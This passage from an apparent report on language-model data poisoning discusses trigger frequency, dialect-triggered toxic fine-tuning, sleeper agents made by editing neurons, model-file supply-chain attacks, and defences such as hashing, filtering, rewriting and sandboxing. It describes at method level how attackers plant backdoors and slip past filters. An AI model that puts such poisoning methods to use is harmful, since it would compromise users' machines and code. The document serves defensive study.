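| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 0.025% | 2.5 million |
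| Every second document | 500 million | 0.00005% | 1.25 billion |

The calculation may also explain why Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant as the training data grows. If the trigger never occurs naturally, every example of it is poisoned, however much clean text is added. If the trigger occurs in ordinary text, ten times as much clean text brings about ten times as many clean examples of it, so an attacker might need ten times as many poisoned documents. The constant number may therefore apply only to rare triggers. Similarly, common trigger words needed more poisoned examples than rare ones in small classifiers.

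However, what a model learns may not follow these shares. A model may learn to react to a common feature in only one setting, as with "make" at the end of a finished request, and clean examples from other settings then do little to weaken the backdoor. For example, many news articles contain the word "anthropic", but few contain instructions for a computer to do something with a file path. A model can also learn a backdoor from a document that states the rule, without seeing many examples of the trigger followed by the payload. A backdoor that works once in a thousand attempts may still be useful to an attacker if the payload takes over a computer.

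Backdoors with common triggers could be less likely to survive clean training after pretraining, because ordinary chat data would contain many examples of those triggers with normal replies. Paths containing "anthropic" are probably rare in such data, so the agent experiment is weak evidence about whether a backdoor with a more common trigger would survive.

The poor results from imitation transcripts suggest that triggers based on a conversation's structure would be hard to plant through web text. An outsider doesn't know which chat template a developer will use, and most web pages contain nothing like a ninth reply from an assistant. A length trigger would also be difficult to plant, because developers often join several documents into one long input for pretraining, so a page's length no longer matches the length of the input the model receives.

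### Fine-tuning sets and downloaded models

An attacker can control a much larger share of a fine-tuning set than of a large web dataset. 250 poisoned documents make up 0.000025% of a billion web pages, but 2.5% of a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples.

Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) tested a dialect as a style trigger in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* They wrote prompts in African American Vernacular English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans, and paired them with toxic replies based on stereotypes. They then mixed these examples with ordinary instructions and fine-tuned two small Llama models. In one test, they poisoned 1% of the data, using about 40 poisoned examples alongside 4,000 clean ones. The smaller model's replies to prompts in the dialect became markedly more toxic, while the poison had comparatively little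 effect on its replies to standard English.

The clean instructions probably contained very little of the dialect, so nearly all the examples with the trigger were poisoned. This resembles the top row of the table, even though the dialect is common outside the dataset. Anyone who normally writes in the dialect would set off the backdoor without knowing it existed.

Microsoft researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) treat this later stage as a supply-chain problem. In *Trained to betray*, they warn that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can make coding agents run an attacker's program on the user's machine. Unlike a web page, a poisoned fine-tuning set or checkpoint can affect an agent without first passing through a developer's web filters and pretraining.

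A few poisoned examples may still not be enough to plant a reliable backdoor. *Kerkoporta* (2026) reports that doing so in a modern coding agent took more than fine-tuning on a few poisoned task records. Fine-tuning also made the agents worse at ordinary tasks at first, although brief reinforcement learning restored most or all of their ability and left the backdoor working. This extra training is possible for someone who publishes a finished model, but not for someone who only contributes a few examples to another company's dataset.

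A publisher can also plant a backdoor without poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how researchers turned a capable agent into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons. The technique, called Lazarus, needs no retraining (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). The researchers also found that agents built on the most capable current models could spot the unusual edits. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, so this doesn't show that the same agents could find a backdoor planted with poisoned data.

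### Known attacks

Researchers built all of these backdoors as demonstrations. The known attacks on AI supply chains have used conventional malicious software. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes files on public model-sharing sites that ran harmful code when someone loaded them. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites one such case, nullifAI, on Hugging Face. In November 2026, two releases of Microsoft's agent-framework package stole cloud login credentials when a user started Python (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*).

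Backdoors work differently from attacks that hide harmful code in a model file, and they need different defenses. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a poisoned model need not contain any harmful code. A file format that stores only the model's weights prevents code from running when someone loads the file, but it can't remove a backdoor, because the backdoor is in the weights.

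Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison two image datasets. They found one suspicious domain, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. In 2023 they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. None of the later papers and reports describes a malicious structural backdoor in a deployed model.

This is only weak evidence that such backdoors don't exist, since many detectors miss structural triggers even in lab tests. But attackers also have easier options. A malicious software package can steal passwords the day someone installs it, while a poisoned web page may take months to reach a model or never reach one.

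### Checking where data comes from

A developer can judge text by where it came from and who could have changed it. This defence doesn't depend on recognising the trigger, so it should work as well against a comma as against "cf". Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments or filtering them separately, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and checking for new comments between crawls.

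For image datasets, Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Several datasets have adopted this, but checking the hashes also rejects images with harmless changes. Of 2.9 million images still online from one older dataset, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, largely because websites resize and re-encode pictures.

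Wikipedia could protect its snapshots by delaying their release to give editors time to revert malicious edits. Editors revert about half of these within five minutes and 90% within a day. Common Crawl is harder to protect because it has no editors who check every page and no trusted original to compare against. A developer could use only trusted sources, but would lose much of the variety that makes web text useful.

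A digital signature lets people who download a model confirm who published it and that nobody has altered it since. However, few publishers on Hugging Face sign their models, according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, and there is no standard check that works across platforms. Even a valid signature can't show whether the publisher trained the model on clean data.

### Removing duplicates and filtering text

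Developers routinely remove duplicate documents, which should stop an attacker who posts the same text thousands of times. But a document-level duplicate filter didn't affect how many of Graf and colleagues' planted comments survived. In the agent experiment, a language model wrote the poisoned documents on 10,000 topics and in up to 50 styles, so few were probably close copies. A structural trigger would make duplicates even easier to avoid, because the poisoned documents wouldn't need to share any phrase.

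Filters can tolerate more false positives in pretraining than in a deployed system. A developer with a billion web pages would hardly notice losing 1% of them by mistake, whereas a chat service that rejected 1% of harmless requests would annoy its users. But a pretraining filter must also miss very little poison. If 250 poisoned documents are enough for a backdoor, an attacker can get past a filter that catches 90% of them by placing 2,500 in the data to be filtered.

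Filtering also depends on poisoned documents being distinguishable from ordinary ones. Documents that state a rule in plain prose look much like other technical writing. Souly and colleagues also cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues in which the trigger never appears in the poisoned text, so a search for it would find nothing even if the defender knew the trigger.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed the effect of gibberish and of repeated instructions but kept about two thirds of planted false claims. Rewriting would probably also change much of the punctuation and clause order, which makes it a promising defence against structural triggers, though the tests didn't include such triggers. A rule stated in prose would be more likely to survive, as most of the false claims did.

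### Limiting what an agent can do

Whatever the trigger, an agent can harm the user's computer only by taking an action. The developer can therefore run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to the rest of the machine, and give it only the permissions its task requires. The system can also block commands that aren't on an approved list or ask a person to confirm risky ones. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* describes such controls as more practical than relying on clean data, especially for ordinary triggers. Deleting file paths from users' requests would make the agent useless, but a defender can still stop it from downloading and running an unknown program.

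These limits also interrupt legitimate work, because programmers often install software with the same kind of command. If the system asks for confirmation every few minutes, users may start to approve requests without reading them. *Kerkoporta* also recommends testing an agent with the tools it will have when deployed, since a backdoor that calls a tool may never appear in a test made up only of questions.

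Restricting an agent's actions helps much less when the payload is part of the work the user asked for. A coding agent needs permission to edit code, and a backdoor could use that permission to add a subtle security flaw suited to the project. A sandbox would protect the computer the agent runs on, but someone would still have to find the flaw before the code went into use. The agent experiment tested only a fixed command, so it doesn't show whether poisoned pretraining data can make a model tailor flaws to a project.
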